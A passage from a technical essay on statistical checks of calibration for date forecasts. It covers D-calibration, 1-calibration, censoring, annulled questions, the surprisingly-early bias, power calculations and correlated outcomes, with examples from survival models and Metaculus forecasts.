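Ghawami checked each model at the median event time among the patients in the test. This rule is consistent, but it makes the date depend on the outcomes, which can bias the comparison. If ten questions share the same forecast distribution and the checker stops right after the fourth event, the observed number is always 4, but a calibrated forecaster's expected number at that moment averages 10 × 4/11, or 3.64. Events therefore seem to come early. Stopping just before the fourth event makes them seem late, because 3 events have been observed against the same 3.64. Someone who checks forecasts because a surprising event has just happened unintentionally introduces the first bias.

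Searching for the worst date raises the false-positive rate far more. Suppose a checker follows z for a large set of questions with the same forecast distribution as the cutoff level rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Even if the forecaster is calibrated, |z| will exceed 1.96 at some point about a third of the time, so a checker who reports only the worst date has a false-positive rate of over 30%, not 5%.

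The checker should therefore fix the date of the check and the groups before seeing any outcomes, ideally when the forecaster answers the questions. The checker can also schedule several checks, such as one at the end of every second year, if the significance level accounts for the repeated tests. With two planned dates, testing at 2.5% on each keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%.

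## What errors can a passed check hide?

The forecaster who swapped the distributions for bridges and treaties passed the KM-calibration check, but the PIT values showed the mistake. Tests of PIT values can miss other errors because they pool all the questions, so a forecaster can pass with two large errors that cancel.

### Two kinds of question

Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are about product launches and half are about new laws. Launches come earlier than forecast, and their PIT values have density 2(1 − u). Laws come later than forecast, and their PIT values have density 2u. The density for the whole set is the average of the two,

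$$\frac{2(1 - u) + 2u}{2} = 1,$$

which is uniform.

Both errors are large. The share of launches with a PIT value at or below u is 1 − (1 − u)², so launches happen at twice the forecast rate throughout (a hazard ratio of 2). For laws, the share is u² and the hazard ratio is 2u/(1 + u), which starts at zero and is still only 2/3 when F reaches 0.5.

If every cutoff level is 0.5, about 75% of the launches and 25% of the laws will have resolved, which is 50% of the whole set, as forecast. The Kaplan–Meier curve follows the calibrated line up to 0.5, the observed and expected event counts in the log-rank test roughly match, and the bins of D-calibration and A-calibration fill correctly. 1-calibration also misses the error, because it sorts questions by forecast probability and these all have the same one. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not reveal the error.

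This forecaster passes more often than a calibrated one. Each outcome has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a true 50% chance, so the total varies less than the test assumes. In a large set of forecasts, a test of the count at the cutoff would reject this forecaster about 2.4% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

Sorting the questions by kind reveals the problem. With 20 questions of each kind, typically 15 launches and 5 laws have resolved, when the forecasts imply 10 of each. The 1-calibration statistic is then 10 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.007. The earlier pass also depended on the mix of launches and laws. If the next set contains only launches, three-quarters of the events will happen by a date for which the forecaster gave a 50% probability.

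### When D-calibration and 1-calibration disagree

Haider and colleagues prove that a model can pass either of these checks and fail the other. They use eight imaginary patients, none of them censored. The model gives four patients a 25% chance of dying by a chosen time and the other four a 75% chance.

| | Deaths by the chosen time, 25% group | Deaths by the chosen time, 75% group | PIT values below 0.5 | PIT values above 0.5 |
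|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1-calibrated only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| D-calibrated only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the 1-calibrated case, the right number of patients in each group die by the chosen time, but seven of the eight deaths come after the patient's predicted median survival time.

In the D-calibrated case, all four low-risk patients die before their predicted medians and all four high-risk patients die after theirs. The errors cancel, as they did for launches and laws, but 1-calibration can detect them here because the two groups have different forecast probabilities. Eight patients are too few for a significant result (p = 0.26), but with 80 patients in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 2 in a million.

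The two checks also disagreed on real data. An accelerated failure time model for glioblastoma passed 1-calibration at the 50th and 75th percentiles of survival time but failed D-calibration (p < 0.001). That failure is fairly strong evidence of miscalibration, since only 17% of the patients were censored and D-calibration tends to pass models too easily. A penalised Cox model for glioma passed D-calibration (p = 0.128) but failed 1-calibration at all five times tested. This result is harder to interpret because 44% of the patients were censored, so the D-calibration p-value was probably too high, and because Haider and colleagues used the D'Agostino–Nam version of 1-calibration, which can reject too often under censoring.

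Two models that did well on D-calibration often failed 1-calibration. The penalised Cox model passed 1-calibration at the 50th percentile on only one of the eight datasets, and multi-task logistic regression passed at the 75th percentile on three. Someone who runs only D-calibration could therefore miss many errors in the probabilities for particular dates.

### The same curve for every question

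A forecaster can pass the check without knowing anything about individual questions. Suppose the forecaster uses the base rate, the share of all events in the population that happen by each date, as F for every question. For a question drawn at random, the chance that the event happens by date t is then exactly F(t), so the proof that PIT values are uniform still applies. Haider and colleagues prove that a Kaplan–Meier curve given to every patient is D-calibrated in large samples, and they call it the least informative of their models.

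For the earlier set of bridges and treaties, the base-rate forecaster gives every event a 50% chance of happening within a year. Nine in ten bridges then have PIT values at or below 0.5, but only one in ten treaties does, so each half of the scale contains half of the PIT values, as it should. The forecasts are calibrated for the whole set but don't help anyone who wants to know about a particular bridge. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* gives the example of a company-wide curve for staff departures, which can match the overall trend but miss that lower-paid employees tend to leave sooner.

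Calibration therefore has to be read together with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. For date forecasts, a simple measure of sharpness is the time between the dates at which F reaches 10% and 90%. Checking whether the forecasts separate events that happen soon from those that don't is also useful. Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true distribution, reward both calibration and sharpness. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that D-calibration is not a proper scoring rule.

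The cutoff levels of the forecaster with ten questions run from 0.10 to 0.60, but they average 0.35 for both the four resolved questions and the six open ones. If the forecasts were calibrated, the average would typically be about 0.41 for the resolved questions and 0.32 for the open ones. A forecaster who gave every question 0.35 would have expected the same 3.5 events and would also have passed the count at the cutoff. Four events are too few to tell whether the differences between this forecaster's probabilities mean anything.

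### Forecasts given to the wrong patients

In his audit of cancer models, Ghawami shuffled one model's survival curves for a fifth of a breast-cancer dataset, as a control that ought to fail. But the shuffled predictions passed D-calibration (p = 0.80).

Ghawami says the forecasts passed D-calibration because their curves are coarse. The test assumes continuous distributions, and he concludes that it has no power at this resolution, so he left it out of the audit.

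Censoring probably contributed more than coarseness, which is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If every date of death were known, there could be only four or five distinct PIT values, so at least half of ten bins would be empty and the test would normally reject. But about 85% of the patients in the dataset were censored, so a fifth of it had roughly 30 deaths among 200 patients, and the test used the shuffled curves to spread the other 170 patients over the bins. Some errors would also have cancelled, because high-risk patients with low-risk curves die early relative to the forecast and low-risk patients with high-risk curves die late.

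The shuffled curves failed 1-calibration, but they had also failed it before the shuffle (p = 0.018). The control is therefore better evidence that D-calibration can miss a serious error than that 1-calibration reliably detects one.

### Checking calibration within groups

The remedy for errors that cancel out is to require uniform PIT values within each group of similar cases as well as in the whole set. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* calls this conditional calibration.

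Separating launches from laws is easy once someone suspects that the difference matters. For differences nobody suspects, the paper proposes a search. It describes each case by numerical features, such as a patient's age and weight, multiplies each feature by a randomly chosen number, and adds the results. A "slab" is the group of cases whose total falls between two limits. The search tries many sets of multipliers and limits to find the slab with the worst calibration among those that hold at least a third of the cases. A group picked because its calibration looks bad will usually look worse than it is, so the search uses a quarter of the test cases and the final score is calculated on the other three-quarters.

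This check takes a lot of data. The paper ran it on only the 10 larger of its 15 datasets. In datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, the search sometimes found a slab containing none of the cases reserved for the final score. The paper used only a tenth of each dataset for testing, so this happened with fewer than about 100 test cases. Someone checking date forecasts has no model to train and can use every question for testing, but open questions provide less information than resolved ones. The score handles open questions with the same spreading rule as D-calibration, so it can also make forecasts look better calibrated than they are.

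Repairing the forecasts is harder than finding the fault. The paper's method adjusts the probability scale until the pooled PIT values are uniform. The pooled values for launches and laws are already uniform, so the method would leave those forecasts unchanged. The paper proves that its method achieves conditional calibration in large samples if the original model converges to the correct distribution for each case, but acknowledges that this may not happen in practice. No method can guarantee conditional calibration in a finite sample without such assumptions. Even so, the score for the worst slab improved in 64 of 69 comparisons, 29 of them statistically significant.

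For a small set of date forecasts, it is more practical to choose two or three groups in advance, such as topics or short and long time horizons, because testing many groups creates false alarms. If a forecaster is calibrated in ten separate groups and the checker tests each at the 5% level, at least one test will wrongly reject calibration about 40% of the time. Dividing the significance level by the number of groups prevents this, but makes each test less likely to find a real error.

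### Should p-values rank forecasters?

Simonsen and Waagepetersen accept p-values as scores, at least for models tested on matching data. When two models are tested with the same cases, bins and censoring, the one with the higher A-calibration p-value generally has smaller gaps between observed and expected counts.

Haider and colleagues say that p-values "are not intended to be ranked". One reason is that a valid test gives a calibrated forecaster a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two calibrated forecasters answer separate sets of questions, there is an 18% chance that, by luck alone, one will get a p-value below 0.3 and the other a p-value above 0.7.

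P-values also depend on the number of questions. Suppose two forecasters give every event a 50% chance of happening by the cutoff, and 60% of each forecaster's events happen. With 12 events out of 20, the p-value is 0.37. With 120 out of 200, it is 0.005. Both forecasters have made the same error, but ranking by p-value puts the one with fewer questions ahead.

Censoring can also distort the ranking of forecasters, even when they answer the same questions, because D-calibration smooths the bins more when cutoff levels are low.

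In the study by Haider and colleagues, ranking by D-calibration p-value would put the single Kaplan–Meier curve first or joint first on all eight datasets, ahead of models that distinguish between patients. It is better to compare forecasters by the size of their errors, with confidence intervals. Both forecasters above have an observed share of 60%, but the rough 95% interval is 39% to 81% for the one with 20 questions and 53% to 67% for the one with 200.

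## When do date forecasts meet the assumptions of these checks?

Every check that uses open questions assumes that, given the forecast, the event date is independent of the censoring date. This means that once we know the forecast, learning when or why we stopped observing a question must not help us predict when its event will happen. A medical study breaks this assumption if patients stop attending appointments when they feel worse, because those patients will tend to die sooner than similar patients who stay.

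Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three kinds of censoring. Censoring is random if it is unrelated to event times, independent if known features of each case explain any relationship, and dependent if a relationship remains after accounting for those features. They note that researchers generally can't tell from the data which kind they have. Someone checking date forecasts is better placed to judge this than most medical researchers, because they usually know why each question is still open.

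The tests work with PIT values and cutoff levels, not dates, so the independence has to carry over to that scale. Simonsen and Waagepetersen give a short proof that it does. Let T be the event date and C the censoring date, and write U = F(T) for the PIT value and V = F(C) for the cutoff level. For any levels u and v,

$$P(U \le u,\, V \le v) = E\big[P(U \le u \mid F)\,P(V \le v \mid F)\big] = u\,E\big[P(V \le v \mid F)\big] = u\,P(V \le v).$$

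The first step uses the assumption. Once F is fixed, U depends only on the event date and V only on the censoring date, so their probabilities multiply. The second step uses calibration, which makes U uniform whatever the forecast was. The result is the product of their two probabilities, so U and V are independent.

D-calibration relies on this result to spread an open question evenly above its cutoff level, and A-calibration relies on it to estimate how many questions have dropped out at each level.

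### One cutoff date, unequal cutoff levels

A single cutoff date that the checker chose in advance meets the assumption, since a fixed date can't depend on anything. But the second step of the proof requires every forecast to be right, not just the PIT values to be uniform overall. If the forecast errors are related to the cutoff levels, a test can reject a forecaster whose PIT values are uniform overall.

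The forecaster whose product launches came early and whose laws came late shows how this happens. The two errors cancelled when every question had a cutoff level of 0.5. Suppose instead that the forecaster expected the launches soon and the laws much later, giving the launches a cutoff level of 0.8 and the laws 0.2.

Up to 0.2, both kinds are at risk. The share of PIT values above 0.2 is 0.64 for launches and 0.96 for laws, so the Kaplan–Meier curve stands at 0.80, which is correct for the whole set. Every open law then drops out, and only launches remain. Their share falls from 0.64 at level 0.2 to 0.04 at level 0.8, a factor of 1/16. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of PIT values above 0.8 is therefore

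$$0.80 \times \frac{0.04}{0.64} = 0.05,$$

when the true share is 0.20. The estimator passed the weight of the open laws to the launches, as if laws behaved like launches. With the cutoff levels the other way round, the estimate would be 0.30, and the same forecaster would seem to set dates too early instead of too late.

The log-rank test gives a misleading result in the same way. With 30 questions of each kind, about 30 events will have happened, but the accumulated hazard implies only 21. That gives Z = 1.96, at the 5% threshold for concluding that events come early. D-calibration is less affected because it uses the forecast to fill in the laws that are still open. Its five bins would hold 20%, 26%, 22%, 18% and 14% of the weight. With 60 questions, those shares give a statistic of only 2.4, far below the critical value of 9.49.

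Rejecting this forecaster is correct, since the forecasts for both kinds of event are badly wrong. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the forecaster sets dates too late in general. The count at the cutoff helps to locate the error. The total is exactly right, with 30 events expected and 30 observed, but grouping by cutoff level gives about 29 launches observed against 24 expected, and 1 law observed against 6 expected (p = 0.008). The forecaster's high probabilities should have been higher and the low ones lower.

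A checker who gets a rejection from a pooled test should therefore look at high and low cutoff levels separately before describing the error.

### Annulled questions

Forecasting websites sometimes annul a question, which means they close it without a yes or a no. Metaculus, for example, annulled *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?*, which had drawn 118 forecasters. How much an annulment matters depends on the reason for it.

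If a site runs out of money and annuls all its questions on a topic, the annulments are unrelated to the event dates, and the checker can treat those questions as open until the day they were annulled. But questions are often ambiguous because something close to the event has happened. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has 100 questions with a cutoff level of 0.5, and 50 of the events happen. In ten of those 50 cases, people disagree about whether the event meets the wording, and the site annuls the question. If the checker drops these questions, 40 of the remaining 90 events have happened, or 44%. If the checker treats them as open until the annulment, the log-rank test compares 40 events with about 50 expected. Both methods make the forecaster's dates look too early.

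Annulment can also bias the check in the opposite direction. If the site withdraws ten questions because their events have become impossible, 50 of the remaining 90 events (56%) have happened, and the forecast dates look too late. The withdrawn questions should stay in the set and count as open until the cutoff, because the forecaster's probabilities already allowed for the chance that a project would collapse.

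When the reasons for annulment are unclear, the checker can calculate the result twice, first counting every annulled question as an event and then counting none of them. In the first example, this gives 50 and 40 events out of 100. A count of 50 matches the forecasts exactly, while 40 is two standard errors too low, so the conclusion would depend entirely on how the ten disputed questions are counted.

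### Questions chosen because an event looked near

People tend to write questions about things in the news, and an event is more likely to be in the news when it seems close. This does no harm if the forecaster answers after the question is written, because the forecaster can take the same news into account. A forecaster who doesn't has made an ordinary forecasting error, which the check should detect.

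These checks can mislead when someone picks the questions after the forecasts were made. Suppose a forecaster published 100 calibrated forecasts several years ago, each with a cutoff level of 0.30 today, and 30 of the events have happened. A checker who collects the forecasts that people still talk about might include all 30 of these but only 35 of the other 70. The checker would then find 30 events among 65 questions, or 46%, and the forecaster would seem to have set dates much too late.

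None of the tests can correct for the missing questions, because the data contain no record of them. The checker needs a complete list of the forecasts made at the time, or a rule for choosing among them that doesn't depend on what happened later.

### Updated and repeated forecasts

Many forecasters revise their dates while a question is open. An update made on some date already takes into account that the event hasn't happened by then, so its F has to start from zero on that date. If the forecaster has learnt nothing else, the new distribution follows from the old one. For an update on date s, it is

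$$F_s(t) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

The bridge forecast gave a 30% chance of opening by the end of 2021 and 55% by the end of 2022. If the bridge is still closed at the end of 2021, the chance that it opens during 2022 is (0.55 − 0.30)/0.70, or 36%. A checker who starts following the question at the update needs to use this 36% instead of the original 55%.

The choice of which update to check can cause a larger error. Using the last forecast before each event makes that choice depend on the event date. Take 100 events, each with a 20% chance of happening in any year in which it is still pending, and a forecaster who correctly says so every January. After five years, 67 of the events will have happened. A check that uses only the latest forecast for each event would compare forecasts of 20% with an outcome rate of 67%, because it leaves out the earlier years in which the forecaster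 gave 20% and the event didn't happen.

The comments on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* discuss a similar choice for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus's track record page used "resolve time" by default, which scores the forecast that stood when the question resolved. The author preferred "all times", which averages the score over the whole period the question was open, because it contains more information. That average depends less on the final forecast, but the period still ends when the event happens, so a question that resolves early contributes only its early forecasts.

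For a calibration check, it is safer to choose a date, take the forecast that stood on that date for every question then open, and follow each forecast to the cutoff, even if the forecaster later updates it. Suppose that 40 events happen, as the original forecasts implied, and that the forecaster updated shortly before 30 of them because of news that they were near. If the checker stops following each original forecast when it is updated, only 10 events are counted against nearly 40 expected, because follow-up ended just before the other 30 happened.

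The PIT values of repeated forecasts of one event are not independent, even if each forecast is calibrated, because they all depend on the same event date. If a checker enters every forecast twice, a test that assumes independence will reject a calibrated forecaster about 17% of the time at a nominal 5% level. With five copies, the rate is about 38%. Real data can contain far more repetition. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) analysed 435,259 Metaculus forecasts of only 2,018 events, an average of 216 per event. Testing each forecaster separately, with one forecast per event, avoids the repetition, but different events can still be correlated.

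### Forecasts that allow for "never"

If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the bridge never opens, F levels off at 0.85. When the check has a finite cutoff, the simplest approach is to leave F unchanged, because at the cutoff an event that will never happen looks the same as one that will happen later.

Once every question is settled, because its event has either happened or become impossible, the checker can follow F all the way to its ceiling. An event that never happened then counts as right-censored at the ceiling, since its place on the scale lies somewhere between 0.85 and 1. (On the survival scale that most papers use, the same case is left-censored.)

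Moving some questions to the ceiling before the rest are settled is a mistake. Suppose 100 questions each have a cutoff level of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.85, and the forecaster is calibrated. By the cutoff, 30 events have happened and 15 have become impossible, for example because governments have cancelled the projects. If the checker enters those 15 at 0.85 instead of 0.30, the expected number of events in the log-rank test rises from 30 to 53, and the test rejects the calibrated forecaster (Z = −3.2). This happens because the test includes the cancelled projects' waiting time beyond the cutoff but leaves out the events that will happen in those years.

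The alternative to a ceiling is to rescale the PIT values among the events that do happen. Write π for the ceiling. For a calibrated forecaster,

$$P\left(\frac{F(T)}{\pi} \le u \,\Big|\, \text{the event happens}\right) = \frac{P(F(T) \le u\pi)}{\pi} = \frac{u\pi}{\pi} = u,$$

so the rescaled values are uniform between 0 and 1. A PIT value of 0.34 for the bridge becomes 0.34/0.85 = 0.40. If some questions are still open, the events that have already happened are disproportionately early ones, so the checker can't simply test their rescaled values.

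*On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* uses this rescaling to extend D-calibration to patients who can die of one of several causes. Each cause has its own F, which levels off at the probability of dying from that cause. Ordinary D-calibration ignores these ceilings, so its results can be misleading. The paper applies it to a standard estimator that is correct for the whole population in large samples. On breast-cancer data, the test indicated good calibration for deaths from breast cancer but not for deaths from other causes.

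The extended version divides a censored patient among the causes as well as the bins. It assumes that every patient eventually has one of the events, so for date forecasts "never" has to act as the competing event. An open question with cutoff level c then adds the following weight to the rescaled range from 0 to ρ, provided that πρ is above c:

$$\frac{\pi\rho - c}{1 - c}.$$

If the bridge is still closed at a cutoff level of 0.30, setting ρ = 1 gives a forecast probability of 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 that it will eventually open. The other 0.21 is the probability that it never will. Over many questions, a bin should hold its width times the sum of the ceilings. The paper proves that these shares are correct on average when the forecasts are right.

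Like D-calibration, the method has the weakness of filling in outcomes from the forecast. According to the paper, its tests are not very powerful, and most models can pass one or more of them while being poorly calibrated. It recommends comparing the sizes of the errors instead. The paper also seems to describe the pass mark incorrectly. To allow for testing several causes, it multiplies the 5% significance level by the number of causes, but the Bonferroni correction it names divides by that number.

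The checker must also know the ceiling, which the paper estimates from the end of the prediction period. This works only if F has nearly levelled off by then. A date forecast that ends at 0.85 in 2040 could mean a 15% chance of "never" or a 15% chance of some later date, so the forecaster has to say which. The checker can avoid the issue by leaving F as it is and stopping at the cutoff.

### Checking before all the deadlines have passed

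Many questions ask only whether an event will happen by a deadline. Lehmann shows that checking calibration on these questions before their deadlines biases the result, even if the forecaster is perfect. A question resolves as yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve as no only at the deadline, so any question that has resolved before its deadline is a yes. Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias.

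For example, suppose a calibrated forecaster gave a 20% chance to each of 500 events. The deadline has passed for 400 of them, and 80 of those happened. The other 100 have later deadlines, and 10 of those have already happened. Among the 410 resolved questions, 90 events happened, or 22%, so the forecasts look slightly too low.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events with a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every date. At each check before the last deadline, events seemed to happen more often than forecast, and the gap disappeared only once all the deadlines had passed. In the Metaculus data from August 2024, only 35 of the 2,018 events had deadlines after the data were collected. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026 and happened in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the observed frequency by 1.47 percentage points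 for a given forecast. Lehmann reports that the shift is statistically significant, but notes that adding only events that happened could not have lowered the frequency. The size of the shift is therefore more informative than the p-value. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its published track record.

His remedy is to include a question only if its deadline has passed, whether or not it resolved early. This is valid because the deadline was fixed in advance, but it can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, and under this rule nobody can check them until 2038. Lehmann notes that a checker could assume a constant yearly risk instead of waiting. A 30-year probability of 10% would then imply a probability of about 4% by 2019. However, the check would test that assumption along with the forecast.

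Lehmann prefers to collect a full distribution over dates, because the checker can then read off the probability of the event by any cutoff. The count at the cutoff uses this probability, called the cutoff level, directly. Under a calibrated forecast, the PIT values of unrelated events all have the same distribution, so Lehmann is less convincing when he separates his problem from survival analysis on the grounds that unrelated events don't form a population. His objection is fair when applied to pooling raw dates.

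*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) identifies which kinds of date forecast can be scored before the outcome is known. It assumes the same fixed observation period for every forecast, such as seven days for a flood forecast, and excludes cases that drop out at random times. It mainly covers scores for comparing forecasters, not tests of calibration.

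Scoring only the resolved cases can favour the less accurate forecaster. In a simulation of 10,000 products, two forecasters had the same information about when each product would fail. One gave the correct distribution and the other predicted failures too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted failures too soon had the lower average penalty, 0.237 against 0.315, because they were mostly the products that failed early.

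The solution is to score all the cases, but only up to the end of the observation period τ. One such score is

$$\int_0^{\tau} \big(\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\big)^2\,ds,$$

where t is the event time and the indicator is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. At each moment it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and what has happened so far. It needs neither the event times after τ nor the forecast after τ, so it also works when a forecast gives some probability to "never". With τ at six months, the correct forecaster came out ahead, with a penalty of 0.232 against 0.275.

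A forecaster may give only a summary of the distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that medians, other quantiles and intervals between quantiles can still be scored fairly, but that the mean can't. Two distributions can be identical up to the cutoff but have different means because they differ afterwards, so no score based on the data so far can show which mean is right. Scores also can't distinguish between quantiles beyond the cutoff. In a check at the end of 2026, medians of 2031 and 2046 get the same score, because both imply only that the event probably won't have happened yet.

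Even a valid score can rank forecasters differently as time passes. In the same simulation, one forecaster had good information but predicted failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The better-informed forecaster was ahead at six months (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better) but behind at twelve (0.943 against 0.920). The forecasts hadn't changed, but the longer period included more of the later months, when the better-informed forecaster's predictions were worse.

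## How many resolved questions does a useful test need?

The usefulness of a test of date forecasts depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of questions. Ten thousand questions with cutoff levels of 0.0001 would produce only about one event, too few to judge a forecaster. Medical researchers plan trials in the same way. *Simple Survival End Point Calculator* (2026) describes L. S. Freedman's 1982 response to the many cancer trials that had enrolled too few patients. His formula for the log-rank test gives the number of events a trial must observe, and researchers work out the number of patients from that.

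### The events needed for 80% power

The log-rank test estimates the hazard ratio as O/E, the observed number of events divided by the expected number. A count of d events typically varies by about √d, which is a relative error of 1/√d. A small relative error in a ratio is an absolute error of the same size in its logarithm, so

$$\text{s.e.}\left[\ln \frac{O}{E}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

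If the forecaster is calibrated, the true logarithm is zero. A two-sided 5% test rejects calibration when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to reject 80% of the time, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. With θ for the true hazard ratio, this requires

$$\sqrt{d}\,|\ln \theta| = 1.96 + 0.84, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \left(\frac{2.80}{\ln \theta}\right)^2.$$

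The number of questions needed then depends on their cutoff levels. If events come at θ times the forecast rate, where θ is the hazard ratio, a question with cutoff level c resolves by the cutoff with probability 1 − (1 − c)^θ. For a cutoff level of 0.2 and a hazard ratio of 2, that probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The formula gives 16.3 events before rounding, so the test needs 16.3/0.36 = 45.3 questions, which rounds up to 46.

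| True hazard ratio | Events needed | Questions needed at a cutoff level of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 158 | 648 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 168 |
| 2 | 17 | 46 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 |

A hazard ratio of 2 is a large error. For a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly risk and puts the median date ten years away, it means the true median is five years away. With seven events, the expected estimate of the log hazard ratio is √7 × 0.693 = 1.83 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 threshold, so the test detects this error only about 45% of the time.

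The formula assumes that E contains no error. That holds for a forecaster's stated distribution but not for a base rate estimated from past cases. In *One-Sample Log-Rank Tests with Consideration of Reference Curve Sampling Variability*, Danzer, Feld and colleagues (2021) simulated trials that took their benchmark from historical patients. When the historical group was as large as the new one, the classical test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 16% to 20% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

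At a fixed cutoff, the formula also somewhat overstates the power to detect events that come earlier than forecast. An exact two-sided test of the count on 46 questions has only 62% power against a hazard ratio of 2, and reaching 80% takes about 60 questions. The formula is more accurate if the checker waits for a set number of events, as in the event-driven trials modelled in *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* (2026). For a calibrated forecaster with independent questions, the hazard accumulated by the 17th event is the sum of 17 independent exponential variables with mean 1. This gives an exact test with 77% power against a hazard ratio of 2 and 84% against a ratio of one half. However, the checker can't know in advance when the 17th event will come. Testing after every event requires a method designed for repeated testing, such as the one in *The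 Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020).

### Why dates set too early are harder to detect

Suppose a checker has ten independent questions, each with a cutoff level of 0.2. The table gives the exact probability of each number of events by the cutoff.

| Events by the cutoff | Calibrated | Hazard ratio 2 | Hazard ratio ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.065 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.164 | 0.205 |
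| 3 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.242 | 0.013 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 0.271 | 0.002 |

A one-sided 5% test for forecast dates that are too late rejects calibration if five or more events happen. A calibrated forecaster would see that many 3.3% of the time. If events happen at twice the forecast rate, the test has 27% power.

The corresponding test for dates set too early has no power. The most extreme result in that direction is that none of the ten events happens, and a calibrated forecaster would see that 10.7% of the time. The test therefore can't reject the forecasts even if all ten events are impossible.

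When a test has few questions, late events are harder to detect than early ones. If ten forecasts imply two events, the observed number can be eight higher but at most two lower. Observing no events rejects calibration at the one-sided 5% level only if the product of 1 − c across the questions is at most 0.05, where c is the forecast probability that a question's event happens by the cutoff. That means an accumulated hazard of at least 3.0. With c at 0.2, this takes 14 questions, and even then the test has only 21% power against a hazard ratio of one half. The asymmetry persists in larger sets because late events leave fewer events to count. An exact two-sided test needs about 120 questions for 80% power against a ratio of one half, twice as many as against a ratio of 2.

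Higher cutoff levels help. For the ten questions A to J, seeing no events would be enough to reject the forecasts. But those questions also make a weak test. Rejecting the forecasts as too low would take seven events, which would happen only about a quarter of the time if the true rate were twice the forecast rate.

A lack of events does give some evidence against the opposite error, forecasting dates that are too late. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) describes how banks can calculate an upper limit on the default probability for borrowers who hardly ever default. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the 95% upper limit is 0.47%. For ten questions and no events, the same method gives an upper limit of 26% on the probability of an event by the cutoff. The forecaster said 20%, so the upper limit corresponds to a hazard ratio of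 1.34. The data can't show that the dates are too early, but they are fairly good evidence that events aren't arriving at twice the forecast rate.

### How shared causes shrink the evidence

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent. If any two outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent outcomes by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of independent questions is therefore

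$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}.$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) attributes this adjustment to Kish's work of 1965. With 41 questions and an average correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective number is 41/9, or about 4.6. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. With a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number for 41 questions is about 14.

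The outcomes of AI questions probably share causes. Better chips, more investment or a new training method could bring many of them forward at once, and an export ban or a funding collapse could delay them. Dillon makes this point in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* about his own analysis, which included 41 date questions, seven of them resolved. He expects faster progress to make several open questions resolve together, and he warns that p-values that assume independence are therefore too low.

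AI benchmark scores are also correlated with each other. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 79.4% of the variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. A model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicts each AI system's benchmark scores well from one capability number, although some systems are unusually strong in one area, such as coding.

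None of these figures can serve as ρ. They measure differences between strong and weak AI systems, and a forecaster may have expected much of that difference. ρ should measure the correlation between the surprises, meaning whatever is left after the forecasts have allowed for expected progress. That correlation could be much lower, and benchmark data can't show how much lower. Still, a set of AI questions is less protected against correlated surprises than a set about many subjects. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate its confidence, but suggests that the variety of their subjects reduces the problem somewhat.

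### False rejections from a single surprise

Correlation between outcomes also makes tests reject calibrated forecasters too often. Suppose 41 questions each have a cutoff level of 0.2. An exact two-sided test that assumes independence rejects calibration if three or fewer events occur, or 14 or more. If the outcomes are independent, it rejects a calibrated forecaster 4.9% of the time. Now suppose progress is faster in some possible histories than in others, so the share of events due by the cutoff varies. If this share follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.2, and any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the same test rejects a calibrated forecaster 58% of the time. The dates appear too early in 36% of the histories and too late in 22%. With a correlation of 0.05, the test still rejects about a quarter of the time.

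In such a case, the forecaster has in effect made one error, about the pace of progress, but the test counts it dozens of times.

Bank regulators allow for correlated defaults by raising the critical values. *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) considers 1,000 loans, each with a 1% forecast probability of default, so ten defaults are expected. If defaults are independent, the critical value for a one-sided 5% test is 15 defaults. With a correlation of 0.2 between the borrowers' underlying financial conditions, it rises to 39 or 42, depending on the approximation.

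The standard model for such calculations, which *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) also uses, works for questions with different cutoff levels. Each question i has a score

$$A_i = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1 - r}\,U_i,$$

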